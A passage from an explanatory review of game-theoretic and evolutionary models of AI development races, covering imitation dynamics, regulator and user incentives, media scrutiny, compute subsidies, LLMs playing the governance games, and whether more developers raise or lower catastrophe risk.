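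Monitoring makes little difference in a short race because an Unsafe developer can still win the prize after being caught. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which a caught developer loses its market share for many later rounds, and the short-race results stayed the same. A regulator that could take away the prize would have a much larger effect.

### When the prize is far off

If the race takes a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, so the outcome depends on everyday earnings. Speed has no effect on whether developers earn more from joint safety or joint racing. With no monitoring and the same b and c, they earn more from joint safety when p_r is above 0.5.

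Conditional safety is now useful, since a developer that falls one round behind loses very little. It is risk-dominant over Always Unsafe when p_r is above 0.25, while Always Safe needs p_r above 0.64. Han and colleagues therefore find the opposite dilemma. When p_r is between 0.25 and 0.5, conditional safety tends to spread although developers would earn more if they all raced. Monitoring can have a similar effect. If p_fo is 0.6, Always Safe is risk-dominant at every level of private risk, but developers would earn more by all racing whenever p_r is below about 0.22. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in these cases.

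The finding for unmonitored races depends on how the model assigns risk. From the second round on, a conditionally safe developer facing an Unsafe rival also plays Unsafe, but the model doesn't apply the private risk to it. If both developers faced that risk, conditional safety would be risk-dominant only when p_r was above 0.5, the same cutoff above which joint safety becomes better, so the excess caution would disappear. The two cutoffs also coincide in a version by Han and colleagues in which a disaster wipes out both developers' earnings. In long races, but not short ones, this shared loss makes Unsafe play more common, because a careful developer also loses its earnings if its rival's risk-taking causes a disaster.

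The recommendation to encourage risk-taking also needs a broader measure of welfare than the model uses. Han and colleagues define social welfare as the developers' average payoff, so an accident that harmed the public would reduce it only through the developers' own losses.

### Imitation and Nash equilibrium

In a very large population, randomness averages out and the share of each strategy changes smoothly. The standard description is the replicator equation,

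rate of change of x_i = x_i(f_i − f̄),

where x_i is the share of developers using strategy i, f_i is that strategy's fitness and f̄ is the population's average fitness. Strategies that earn more than average grow, and the others shrink. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2021) explains that this equation follows from a simple learning rule. Each player compares itself with a random other, and if the other earned more, copies it with a probability proportional to the difference.

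A rest point is a mix of strategies that the equation leaves unchanged. Every stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium, and so is any point where a population settles after starting with every strategy present. A strict Nash equilibrium, in which any player who deviated alone would do worse, is always stable, but some other Nash equilibria are not. For example, when p_r is 0.7 in a short race, all Safe, all Unsafe, and a mix of 82 per cent Safe are all equilibria, but the smallest disturbance pushes the population away from the mix.

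*Medical prescribing and antibiotic resistance*, which applies the replicator equation to doctors, points out that the process ends at a Nash equilibrium in games where it converges. Replicator dynamics therefore mainly select among Nash equilibria. In games such as rock-paper-scissors, the population can cycle without settling. The same work traces early steps towards a dynamic theory to a passage in Nash's 1950 doctoral dissertation.

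Biologists use a stricter condition than Nash equilibrium, called evolutionary stability. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, in a population that uses it, it earns more than any alternative, or if it earns the same as an alternative but does better against that alternative than the alternative does against itself. Every evolutionarily stable strategy forms a Nash equilibrium with itself, but some strategies that do so are not evolutionarily stable. In a very long race with no monitoring and p_r at 0.55, a population of conditionally safe developers is in a Nash equilibrium, because each earns about 1.0 and an Always Unsafe newcomer would earn about 0.9. However, Always Safe also earns 1.0 there, so it can replace conditional safety by chance, even though no developer has a reason to switch. If Always Safe becomes common enough, Always Unsafe can spread too, because it earns 1.08 against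 an Always Safe developer.

In finite populations with mutation, behaviour varies around the equilibrium. Fernández Domingos and Han built a small evolutionary model of their experimental race and found that the strategies it favours match the game's Nash equilibria. Conditional safety, for instance, is the only equilibrium strategy in the model when the maximum private risk is 0.9. *Humans Are More Diverse* reports a benchmark for the same race that predicts 99.2 per cent Unsafe play at low risk, 98.0 per cent at medium risk and 1.9 per cent at high risk. An exact equilibrium analysis would predict no Unsafe play at high risk, and the 1.9 per cent comes from mutation and chance.

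Which equilibrium players reach depends on the learning rule as well as the payoffs. The replicator equation eliminates strictly dominated strategies if every strategy is present at the start, but the Stanford Encyclopedia describes other plausible rules that can keep them in use. It also reports that economists once hoped evolutionary theory would settle which equilibrium players reach, but it has not. Risk dominance determines the equilibrium for one kind of imitation with rare mutations, but not in general.

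### Developers with unequal connections

In the models so far, every developer is equally likely to meet every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, by Cimpeanu and colleagues, places developers on a network instead. Each developer races against its neighbours, adds up its payoffs, and copies only neighbours. The developers are either Always Safe or Always Unsafe, and β is 1, so payoffs strongly influence copying.

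Cimpeanu and colleagues first tried a square grid of 1,024 developers with four neighbours each. The results were almost the same as in a fully mixed population of 100, and using eight neighbours made little difference. They then tried "scale-free" networks of 1,000 developers, who still average four connections each, though a few hubs have many more. They ran 25 simulations on each of ten networks of each type. Unsafe play became less common across almost the whole range of short races, especially when a developer's rivals also tended to compete with each other. The dilemma zone shrank but did not disappear, and near its lower end, where the risk is small, the network did not make development safer.

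Hubs may help because a Safe hub earns more once its neighbours copy it, whereas an Unsafe hub earns less. In a short race with the earlier values and p_r at 0.5, a Safe hub with 30 rivals, half of them Safe, earns 774 in total. A small developer with four rivals can earn at most 305, so the hub's neighbours tend to copy it. Once they all have, the hub earns 1,530. An Unsafe hub earns 2,286 against Safe neighbours, but they copy it too, and its earnings then fall to 1,155.

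This advantage depends on adding up each developer's payoffs from all its races. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's total by its number of rivals, the results were roughly those of a mixed population. The networks therefore help only if being in more races makes a developer look more successful, which it doesn't if developers compare profit per market.

They also made some developers permanently Safe, starting with the best connected. In short races in the dilemma zone, making the hubs permanently Safe sharply increased safety among the rest. In long races, one permanently Safe developer in the largest hub, 0.1 per cent of the population, was usually enough to make everyone Safe, even where developers would have earned more by racing. In a mixed population, making 10 per cent of developers permanently Safe hardly affected the others.

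This suggests that regulators should concentrate on the most connected companies. But the modeled network has a thousand developers, most of which compete with only a few others, whereas the leading AI companies all compete with each other, so none is a hub within that group. The result is more relevant to whether smaller developers would follow a leading company's example than to whether the leaders would restrain each other.

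### Can a few companies behave like a population?

The main objection to these models is that frontier AI is developed by a few companies that plan ahead. *Heterogeneous responsiveness to environmental stimuli* notes that the replicator equation assumes an infinite population from which new players are repeatedly drawn at random. Economists have other models for competition among a few firms that think ahead. Fudenberg and Koh place their work in a tradition, dating from the 1980s, of modeling research races in which firms watch their rivals' progress and respond.

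The usual reply is that evolution here means learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes cultural evolution as a change in beliefs and norms over time, and argues that evolutionary game theory's weaker assumptions about rationality often suit human societies better than those of traditional game theory. A manager who doesn't calculate an equilibrium may still shorten safety testing after seeing a competitor profit from doing so. On this view, the population could be the many teams and start-ups that build AI products, with working practices spreading among them.

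This reply is convincing for decisions that developers make often and whose results they can see. Doctors who prescribe antibiotics, for example, make similar decisions repeatedly and have many colleagues to learn from, and routine product releases are somewhat similar. The reply doesn't work for a race to the first superintelligence, because developers in the model copy strategies that have done well over whole races, and nobody has finished that race. Han and colleagues were thinking of supremacy in a particular domain, and they acknowledge that artificial general intelligence would probably require several races on different timescales, which their model doesn't represent.

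The size of the population also changes the prediction. The main results assume that Z is large. For small Z, the formulas put the cutoff above which imitation favours Safe in a short race at

1 − (Z − 2) / (s(3Z − 2)).

| Number of developers | Cutoff when s = 1.5 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.00 |

Two imitators almost never settle on safety, however great the private risk. With p_r at 0.9, two Safe developers earn 51 each. If one switches to Unsafe, its payoff falls to about 15 and its rival's to 0.6. The rival copies the Unsafe developer because it is doing better, and both end up with 7.7. A developer that planned would go back to Safe, where it had earned more, if it expected its rival to do the same. Imitators compare their payoffs with each other's, so in a small group a strategy can spread because it hurts rivals more than it hurts its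 user.

The objection therefore matters most when private risk is high. When that risk is above 0.67, planners who trust each other can stay Safe, while a few imitators may race even at a risk of 0.8. If the leading companies plan, a model of imitation overestimates racing in this range.

The model may be too optimistic about how much developers can learn from each other's disasters. Developers in the model compare average payoffs, which already include those losses. In a large population with p_r at 0.9, nine out of ten Unsafe developers would lose everything, and the others would see it. Five companies in their first race have no such record to learn from. Until one of them suffers a setback, an Unsafe developer ahead of a Safe rival appears to be on course for about 152 a round, rather than the average of 15 that includes disasters, and copying favours Unsafe at every level of risk.

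## Models that add users, regulators and the press

The race models described so far leave out most of the people who influence whether developers benefit from unsafe development. Some of the researchers behind the evolutionary race models have therefore built models in which users, regulators and journalists also have payoffs and respond to each other. They argue that understanding a developer's incentives requires looking at these other groups as well.

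### Users, developers and regulators

Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, model three populations. In each encounter, a user adopts an AI system or refuses it, a developer builds it safely or unsafely, and a regulator enforces safety rules or doesn't. The members of each population copy others in the same population who earn more. If the user adopts, the payoffs are:

| Developer | Regulator | User's payoff | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
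|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | b_U | b_P − c_P | b_R − c_R |
| Safe | Doesn't enforce | b_U | b_P − c_P | b_R |
| Unsafe | Enforces | εb_U | b_P − u | b_R − c_R − v |
| Unsafe | Doesn't enforce | εb_U | b_P | b_R |

Here b_U is the user's benefit from safe AI, and ε is the fraction of it that remains if the AI is unsafe. A negative ε means unsafe AI does the user more harm than good. The developer earns b_P from a sale, pays c_P for safety and loses u if punished. The regulator pays c_R to enforce the rules and a further v to punish. If the user refuses, nobody earns anything, but safe developers still pay c_P and enforcing regulators still pay c_R.

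The regulator receives its funding, b_R, only when users adopt, as it would if the money came from a tax on AI sales. Adoption therefore funds regulators, enforcement gives developers a reason to be safe, and safety gives users a reason to adopt. But in this basic version the regulator receives the funding whether or not it enforces, so enforcement only costs it money. Regulators stop enforcing, so developers stop paying for safety however large the fine is, and users adopt only if unsafe AI is better than none.

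This assumes that regulators care about their budgets rather than safety. Alalawi and colleagues are thinking of cases such as a government delegating enforcement to private audit firms.

### Paying regulators for catches

One remedy is for the government to reward a regulator that catches an unsafe developer. In a case with values from the paper, b_U, b_P and b_R are 4, c_P and c_R are 0.5, the fine is 1.5, and the reward exceeds the cost of punishing by 1.5. If all users adopt, the best responses are:

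| Developers | Regulators | Who gains by switching | Change in payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Don't enforce | A regulator, by enforcing | 4 to 5 |
| Unsafe | Enforce | A developer, by becoming safe | 2.5 to 3.5 |
| Safe | Enforce | A regulator, by no longer enforcing | 3.5 to 4 |
| Safe | Don't enforce | A developer, by becoming unsafe | 3.5 to 4 |

The last switch leads back to the first row. A user earns 4 from a safe system and 4ε from an unsafe one. If ε is 0.2, the user always does best by adopting. If ε is −0.1, the user does best by adopting as long as more than about 9 per cent of developers are safe.

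The game still has a Nash equilibrium with full adoption, in which two thirds of developers are safe and one third of regulators enforce. But under the replicator equation, populations that start with full adoption and different shares circle this point without reaching it. Over a full cycle, their average shares equal the equilibrium shares. The equilibrium alone therefore predicts the averages correctly but doesn't show that there may be periods when most developers are unsafe and few regulators enforce, which matters if one such period can do permanent damage.

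When unsafe AI harms users, there is also a Nash equilibrium in which users don't adopt AI, developers don't build it safely and regulators don't enforce the rules. Some of Alalawi and colleagues' model runs cycle, and others end in this state. In their model of finite populations with rare mutations, users never come to adopt harmful AI systems, however large the reward.

The cycle arises because the government rewards regulators only for catching unsafe developers. A regulator that keeps every developer safe therefore earns no reward. In the example, paying regulators more than 0.5 for each inspection, whatever they found, would make enforcement their best choice in every case. The government would then have to distinguish a thorough inspection that found nothing from one that never took place. Regulators that planned ahead might also keep enforcing, because they would expect unsafe development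 to return if they stopped.

### Users who check the regulator's record

Alalawi and colleagues' other remedy is conditional trust, which means that users adopt only if the regulator has a reputation for enforcing the rules. In the same example, this changes one of the payoffs that matter when everyone behaves well:

| Choice, when the others behave well | Unconditional trust | Conditional trust |
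|---|---|---|
| User adopts / refuses | 4 / 0 | 4 / 0 |
| Developer is safe / unsafe | 3.5 / 2.5 | 3.5 / 2.5 |
| Regulator enforces / doesn't | 3.5 / 4 | 3.5 / 0 |

A regulator that stops enforcing now loses its funding, so adoption, safe development and enforcement together form a Nash equilibrium. This requires only that the fine exceeds the cost of safety and that the regulator's funding exceeds the cost of enforcement, so the regulator needs no reward for catching unsafe developers.

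If enforcement costs 5 instead of 0.5, a regulator would lose 1 by enforcing, so it doesn't, and conditional users don't adopt. Conditional trust can then leave users worse off. When ε is 0.2, users who adopted anyway would get 0.8 from unsafe AI, while conditional users get nothing.

Universal refusal also remains an equilibrium when enforcement is cheap, but it is less secure. While regulators are lax, conditional users do as well as users who always refuse, because neither group adopts. The conditional strategy can therefore spread by chance. In the example with the reward, once more than about 9 per cent of users are conditional, a regulator gains by enforcing even if every developer is unsafe. The list of Nash equilibria doesn't show that universal refusal can end this way.

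Researchers still use the three-population design. For instance, *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) applies it to AI companies whose systems may create or spread false information.

### When checking costs money

Conditional users in *Trust AI Regulation?* know each regulator's reputation, and learning it doesn't reduce their payoff. Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Trust or Check?* and criticise earlier models for equating trust with adoption. In their model, trusting a developer means checking its behaviour less often. A user and a developer interact for ten rounds, and each check reduces the user's payoff. The model represents the regulator only as a fixed penalty for unsafe development.

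In the main example, a sale is worth 4 to the developer, safety costs 0.5 and the penalty for unsafe development is 0.1. A safe developer earns 3.5 a round. An unsafe one earns 3.9 a round from a user who always adopts, but an average of 0.39 from a user who checks every round and leaves after the first bad experience. If these are the only two kinds of user, unsafe development is more profitable once about 89 per cent of users have stopped checking. When developers are safe, users have a reason to stop checking, since it costs money and finds no problems.

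Bashir and colleagues ran the replicator equation from an equal mix of strategies at three costs of checking. When the cost was low, developers soon became and stayed safe. At a cost of 0.5, safety rose and fell in cycles. At a cost of 1, most users at first adopted without checking, developers exploited them, and adoption collapsed.

Unsafe AI harms users in this example, so it is a Nash equilibrium at all three costs for every user to refuse AI and every developer to build it unsafely. That equilibrium therefore doesn't explain why the same starting mix leads to safety in one case and collapse in another. Raising the penalty above the cost of safety does change the equilibria, because safe development is then stable even when every user adopts without checking.

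### Journalists who investigate, or don't

Most users can't audit an AI company, so they rely on people who report on it. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, add a fourth population, the "commentariat", made up of journalists and other opinion leaders. A commentator who pays c_I to investigate always gives users a correct recommendation. One who doesn't investigate is wrong with probability q. A correct recommendation improves a commentator's reputation by b_I, and a wrong one damages it by c_w. If a share f of users follow recommendations, investigating pays when

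f·q·(b_I + c_w) > c_I.

Suppose that q is 0.5, b_I and c_w are both 1, and an investigation costs 0.5. Commentators then investigate only if more than half of users listen to them. If an investigation costs 5, b_I and c_w must add up to more than 10 for commentators to investigate, even when everybody listens. Commentators therefore stop investigating when it is expensive, when few people follow their advice, when guesses are usually right, or when the audience neither rewards accuracy nor punishes mistakes. Balabanova and colleagues find that unsafe development increases when accurate reporting collapses.

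Commentators in the model investigate either developers or regulators. If they investigate developers, users avoid unsafe products, and developers can shift to safe development without any enforcement. With the earlier payoffs, a q of 0.5 and all users following recommendations, safe development has the higher payoff once more than one commentator in eight investigates. Regulators then have no reason to enforce, because few unsafe products are in use. If commentators investigate regulators instead, their findings give users the information needed for conditional trust, and safe development again depends on large enough fines and enforcement that regulators can afford.

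The model probably makes good reporting look too stable, because it keeps q fixed regardless of how many developers are unsafe. A lazy commentator could recommend every product and be wrong only as often as developers were unsafe. With the payoffs above and everyone listening to commentators, investigating would be worthwhile only if more than a quarter of developers were unsafe. If almost all were safe, commentators would stop investigating, and unsafe development could return in the same kind of cycle that results from rewards for catching unsafe developers.

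### Language models in the roles

Two studies from 2025 give these roles to language models. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o and Mistral Large play the three-population game. In each run, the same model played the user, the developer and the regulator, with no communication between them. The researchers varied the cost of enforcement, the harm from unsafe AI and the reward for catching it. They tested one-round and ten-round versions of the game, with and without conditional trust.

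The results often differed from the evolutionary predictions and from each other. Without conditional trust, the theory usually predicts that users adopt unsafe AI while regulators do nothing. In single-round games, GPT-4o mostly refused to adopt AI when playing the user. When enforcement was expensive, Mistral Large tended to adopt AI as a user, develop it safely as a developer and enforce the rules as a regulator. Conditional trust made GPT-4o more trusting and compliant, as the theory predicts when enforcement is cheap. It had the opposite effect on Mistral Large, which mostly refused to adopt AI, developed it unsafely and didn't enforce the rules.

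Over ten rounds, the rates of safe development and enforcement started high and declined with GPT-4o, while with Mistral Large they fell at first and then recovered. The researchers also assigned the models personalities, such as a risk-averse user or a strict regulator, in single-round games with conditional trust and a low enforcement cost. Most often, users refused, developers chose unsafe development and regulators did not enforce, although the theory predicts the reverse.

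Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that the language models absorbed public distrust of AI companies and regulators from their training data. The results are weak evidence about real institutions, because two language models with the same payoffs behaved in opposite ways and GPT-4o sometimes chose an action that was worse for it whatever the other players did. When unsafe AI still has some value and trust is unconditional, a user gets at least 0.8 by adopting and 0 by refusing, yet GPT-4o mostly refused when enforcement was expensive. The single-round games also don't directly test the evolutionary predictions, which describe what happens after players have copied each other's strategies for a long time.

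Balabanova and colleagues had the same two language models play single rounds of their four-population game. As in the theory, both models investigated more as commentators when accuracy brought a large enough reputational benefit, and neither enforced as a regulator when commentators were watching developers. But they also rarely enforced when commentators were watching regulators, even though regulators in the theory then have a reason to enforce.

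The prompt may have contributed to such differences. To avoid loaded words, Balabanova and colleagues labelled every choice "Option A" or "Option B", without explaining which was which. Their printed prompt mentions fast development before cautious development, but Option A has the payoffs of cautious development. The order is also reversed for users and regulators. A language model that matched the options to the order of the description, instead of working from the payoffs, would have given the opposite answer to the one its reasoning supported.

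### Developers who reward and punish each other

Developers can also put pressure on each other without a regulator. In the incentives paper from 2020, Han and colleagues add two strategies to their race. A developer using either strategy always plays Safe. Under the first, it also slows a rival that has just played Unsafe, and under the second, it speeds up a rival that has just played Safe. A developer could slow a rival by reporting its misconduct to the media or refusing to collaborate, and could speed one up by sharing staff or knowledge. Either action also slows the developer that takes it.

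Sanctions can work even when they are inefficient. Suppose that Unsafe has a speed of 1.5, Safe has a speed of 1, and a sanction reduces both speeds by 1. The sanctioning developer stops, while its Unsafe rival continues at 0.5 and still wins. But the rival needs about 198 rounds instead of 67, so its average payoff per round falls by about two thirds. Imitation then favours the sanctioning strategy over Unsafe when private risk is above about 0.60, compared with 0.78 for ordinary Safe play. Like the original cutoffs, this result assumes that developers care about their payoff per round. If they cared about their total payoff, a sanction that left the winner unchanged would have almost no effect.

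Efficient sanctions can cause what Han and colleagues call over-regulation. If a sanction reduces its user's speed by only 0.1 and the rival's by 1, the sanctioning developer wins the race, and imitation favours sanctioning over Unsafe at any level of risk. At a private risk of 0.1, two Unsafe developers earn about 69 each per round and two Safe ones earn 51, so the sanction slows development that would have benefited both, though Han and colleagues again count only the developers' earnings.

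Rewards avoid this problem but are harder to sustain. An ordinary Safe developer accepts a reward without giving one in return, so it always does better than a rewarding developer. Rewarding strategies therefore remain rare, but they can replace Unsafe play and then give way to ordinary Safe play. If a reward reduces the giver's speed by 1.5 and increases the rival's by 3, rewarding is favoured over Unsafe when private risk is above about 0.44. Han and colleagues find that sanctions usually reduce Unsafe play at least as much as rewards do, except when rewards slow the giver a lot but are very effective. They recommend rewards when the level of risk is unknown and sanctions when it is clearly high.

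### The price of computing power

Suppliers of computing power, or compute, can influence every developer at once. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Unlike the population models, this one is a race, and the researchers solve it numerically for Nash equilibrium. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, and a disaster costs every developer. Performance p and safety s, measured as the odds that a developer does not cause a disaster, are

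p = B·X_p^β and s = A·X_s^α / p^θ,

where X_p and X_s are the compute spent on performance and safety. The exponents β and α measure how quickly each improves with compute, A and B measure productivity, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

When developers are identical, more expensive compute makes disaster less likely if θ is above α/β and more likely if θ is below it. For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is θ = 1. If developers double their spending on both safety and performance, the odds of safety fall by about 16 per cent when θ is 1.5 and rise by about 19 per cent when θ is 0.5. Cheaper compute therefore makes disaster more likely only if the added performance reduces safety by more than the extra safety work increases it.

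Subsidising one developer can raise or lower the risk of disaster. A very large subsidy can make disaster as unlikely as desired, because the recipient's rivals can no longer compete and it can spend heavily on safety. A small subsidy can intensify the race. Subsidising the developer that worries most about disaster can also increase the risk, since its rival may cut safety to keep up. In many cases it is safer to subsidise the less worried developer, because the worried one will not cut safety as much in response. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving many numerical cases and did not prove them.

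The price of compute in this model is set to reduce risk, with no concern for profit, so the supplier isn't really a player. A chip maker or cloud company that earned more by selling more compute might choose a different price, which the model doesn't predict.

### What the added realism costs

Adding actors to a model introduces more parameters that nobody has measured. The three-population model with rewards has nine payoff parameters, and the four-population model has thirteen. Most of the examples set the benefits to users, developers and regulators equal to 4, a convenient choice with no basis in data. The models can show that a fine must exceed the cost of safety, or that checking must be cheap, but they can't determine how large the fine or how cheap the checking would need to be for a real company.

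The population models also leave out most of the competition between developers. Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that theirs doesn't fully capture the AI race and that users can't choose between rival systems. An unsafe developer in their game saves c_P = 0.5 on safety but gains no speed, no customers from its rivals and no larger chance of a prize. If skipping safety measures brought in extra business worth g, a fine would have to exceed c_P + g to deter it, so a fine of 1.5 would no longer work once g was above 1. In a race for a prize of 10,000, such a fine would hardly matter, and users and journalists could make a difference only if their refusal put the prize at risk.

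## Does adding developers make the race more dangerous?

Most of the models described so far have two developers, but more than two companies are building frontier AI, and new ones could enter or existing ones could merge. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging mergers, because most versions of their race are safer with fewer teams. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that two competitors are the most dangerous number and that adding more makes everybody more careful. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach the opposite result with a different model. The answers differ because an extra developer changes different things in each model.

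### Narrower leads

When all capabilities are public, the leader in the race of Armstrong and colleagues chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, up to complete safety. The number of teams, n, therefore matters only through the lead. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and µ, the lead averages µ/(n + 1), because n random points divide the range into n + 1 gaps of equal average length. When µ equals the enmity e, the lead can't exceed e, so the leader's safety averages 1/(n + 1) and the expected risk of disaster is

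1 − 1/(n + 1).

That is 67 per cent for two teams, 75 per cent for three and 83 per cent for five.

These are averages over all possible teams, and a particular newcomer can have a different effect. Suppose enmity is 0.8 and the top two teams have capabilities of 1.0 and 0.8, so the leader's safety is 0.25. A newcomer at 0.5 changes nothing, because only the top two matter. A newcomer at 0.9 halves the lead and reduces safety to 0.125. A newcomer at 1.5 takes the lead by 0.5, which raises safety to 0.625.

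Reducing enmity can lower the risk as much as merging teams. With µ and e both at 1, merging five teams into two would reduce the risk from 83 to 67 per cent, if the merged teams' capabilities came from the same range as before. Halving enmity among the original five would have almost exactly the same effect. In the model of *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, pledging half the prize to good causes halves enmity if developers value those causes as highly as their own profits.

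When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, adding teams does not increase the risk as long as the number of teams, n, is no larger than µ/e, where e is enmity. Up to that limit, all teams take full precautions. With µ at 4 and e at 0.5, the risk is zero with eight teams and 11 per cent with nine.

The effect can reverse when each team knows only its own capability. With enmity at 0.5, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks:

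| Maximum capability µ | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.6% | 72.2% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| 4 | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| 6 | 2.1% | 0.5% |

When five teams compete, a team takes full precautions only if its capability is at least 3, compared with 1.5 when there are two teams. At a µ of 4, this raises the probability that the winner has cut corners from 14 to 24 per cent. But the most capable of five teams is rarely weak, so a winner that has cut corners has usually cut fewer of them. Such a winner has an average 17 per cent chance of causing a disaster, compared with 33 per cent when there are two teams.

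Armstrong and colleagues don't take this as a reason to break up AI projects. They think dividing teams would help only in very specific situations, and that the teams would somehow have to forget each other's capabilities.

### A fixed pool of resources

In that race, each new team brings its own capability. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead ask what happens when more firms share the same total resources. Each firm divides its share between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes doom less likely but delays arrival. As the number of firms grows, they put more of the total into speed. This raises the conditional risk, meaning the chance of doom if any firm achieves AGI.

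An invented example, much simpler than their model, shows how this can happen. N firms have equal shares of a fixed pool of resources. A firm's chance of winning the race is its share of total spending on speed. If it wins, the chance of doom equals the fraction of its resources it spent on speed. Winning safely is worth 1, losing to a safe rival −1, and doom −9. In the Nash equilibrium, each firm spends a fraction (N − 1)/(6N − 1) of its resources on speed.

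| Firms | Spending on speed, and conditional risk | Expected value of being first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.1% | 0.09 |
| 3 | 11.8% | −0.18 |
| 5 | 13.8% | −0.38 |
| 10 | 15.3% | −0.53 |

A firm with one equal rival accounts for half of all spending on speed, so spending 1 per cent more raises its chance of winning by about 0.5 per cent. For a firm with four equal rivals, the same increase raises the chance by about 0.8 per cent, because the firm accounts for only a fifth of the total. A small firm therefore gains more from investing in speed, relative to its existing chance of winning.

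In the last column, the expected value of winning turns negative between two and three firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find such a critical market size in their model. Below it, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI, and above it they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, quotes Dziuda as explaining that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it was in the market, so it may as well try to win. With three firms in the example, each expects −1.35 from racing. A firm that dropped out while the others kept their choices would expect −1.94.

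Tan's two states deploy AGI at an expected loss for the same reason. Here, however, the number of firms determines whether they are in that position, so having fewer firms could get them out of it.

The critical size also matters for limits on computing power. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but the effect on conditional risk reverses at the critical size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can make AI safer when there are few firms, because the firms can do more safety work while also developing faster. In that case, a limit on resources could make each firm's AI more dangerous even as it delayed the AI's arrival. Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

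Even in this model, an additional developer is not always harmful. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can improve welfare in some cases, because it offers a safer route to AGI and can encourage private firms to be more careful. An ordinary start-up has neither advantage, but it may raise money that would otherwise have gone outside AI instead of drawing on a fixed pool. The industry then has more to spend on both speed and safety, and the result for fragmentation alone is no longer enough to determine whether the newcomer adds danger.

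### When more rivals bring more care

Polborn begins with the physicists of the Manhattan Project, some of whom feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Nobody knew whether there was a yield at which this would happen. In his model, each of N players chooses how loosely to restrict its technology, x, and a catastrophe occurs if the highest x exceeds an unknown threshold. Otherwise the players compete for a prize, and player i wins with probability

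x_i^α / (x_1^α + … + x_N^α),

where α measures how strongly the contest rewards looser restrictions. A catastrophe is worth −1 to everyone, losing the contest is worth 0, and winning is worth π.

A player with tighter restrictions than its loosest rival lowers its chance of winning without making anyone safer. All players therefore choose the same x in any equilibrium where they don't randomise. If they value the prize differently, only the player that values it most determines which levels of x are possible, because it has the most to gain from deviating from the shared level. The others match it even if they would prefer more caution.

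Extra players reduce recklessness because slightly relaxing safety precautions is less likely to decide who wins. With N players, it raises a player's chance of winning by an amount proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 0.25 for two players, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten. The main downside doesn't shrink in the same way, because a catastrophe kills the player regardless of how many others it kills.

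In an example where danger rises in proportion to x, Polborn gives the chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium as

1 / (1 + N²(1 + π/N) / ((N − 1)απ)).

With π at 0.1 and α at 3, this is 6.7 per cent for two players and 4.5 per cent for five. With α at 30, a small advantage is often decisive, and the formula gives the values in the middle column below.

| Players | Polborn's formula | After ruling out larger jumps |
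|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 39.2% | 40.5% |
| 5 | 32.0% | 38.0% |
| 10 | 21.1% | 34.4% |

The formula exaggerates how much extra players reduce the risk, because it only rules out gains from a *slight* loosening of restrictions. With five players at a risk of 32 per cent, one that loosened its restrictions by 5 per cent would raise its chance of winning the contest from 20 to 52 per cent. The risk of catastrophe would rise only to 33.6 per cent, so the player would gain and the supposed equilibrium would not be one. The last column gives the lowest risk at which no player would gain from loosening its restrictions, even by a large amount (assuming that players can loosen them that far). The risk is still highest with two players, but going from two to five now reduces it by less than 4 percentage points instead of almost 10.

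The result also depends on who the newcomer is. Polborn adds players while keeping the highest valuation of the prize fixed. If α is 3 and a third player values the prize at 0.2 instead of 0.1, the risk rises from 6.7 to 11.1 per cent, because the other two follow the newcomer. When developers differ a lot in how much risk they will accept, each extra developer raises the chance of a more reckless leader.

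The proof also requires π to be no more than 1, meaning that winning is no better than a catastrophe is bad. Polborn thinks this is true for almost everyone. But a company that cares only about profit might gain several times what it could lose. With π at 4 and α at 3, the formula gives 50 per cent for two players and 53 per cent for three.

These figures describe the safest equilibrium. Maximum recklessness is also always an equilibrium, because no developer can reduce the danger alone. Polborn notes an argument that developers will naturally coordinate on the best outcome, and that they would reach it if they moved one after another. Such coordination is a stronger assumption for ten developers than for two.

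### Why the two results differ

In both the fixed-pool example and Polborn's model, a small increase in recklessness is less likely to win the race when there are more rivals. In the fixed-pool example, a firm's neglect of safety does harm only if that firm wins, and with five equal firms it wins a fifth of the time. The expected harm to the firm from its own neglect therefore falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of firms, which is faster than the benefit falls. In Polborn's model, the least safe technology endangers everyone even if its developer loses the contest, so the expected harm to the developer stays almost the same while the benefit falls.

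Which example fits AI better depends on whether a company's systems can cause a catastrophe even if the company doesn't finish first. If the first superintelligence stops all later ones, the fixed-pool example is closer to the truth. If several companies run systems of similar power, a developer that loses the race may still suffer the consequences of its own carelessness.

But Polborn also assumes that five equally loose systems are no more dangerous than one, because either all of them are safe or none is. That assumption fits a risk determined by physics, such as whether a nuclear explosion can ignite the atmosphere. AI companies, however, could each make a different mistake, so each additional system could add to the danger.

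### Less reckless labs, more total danger

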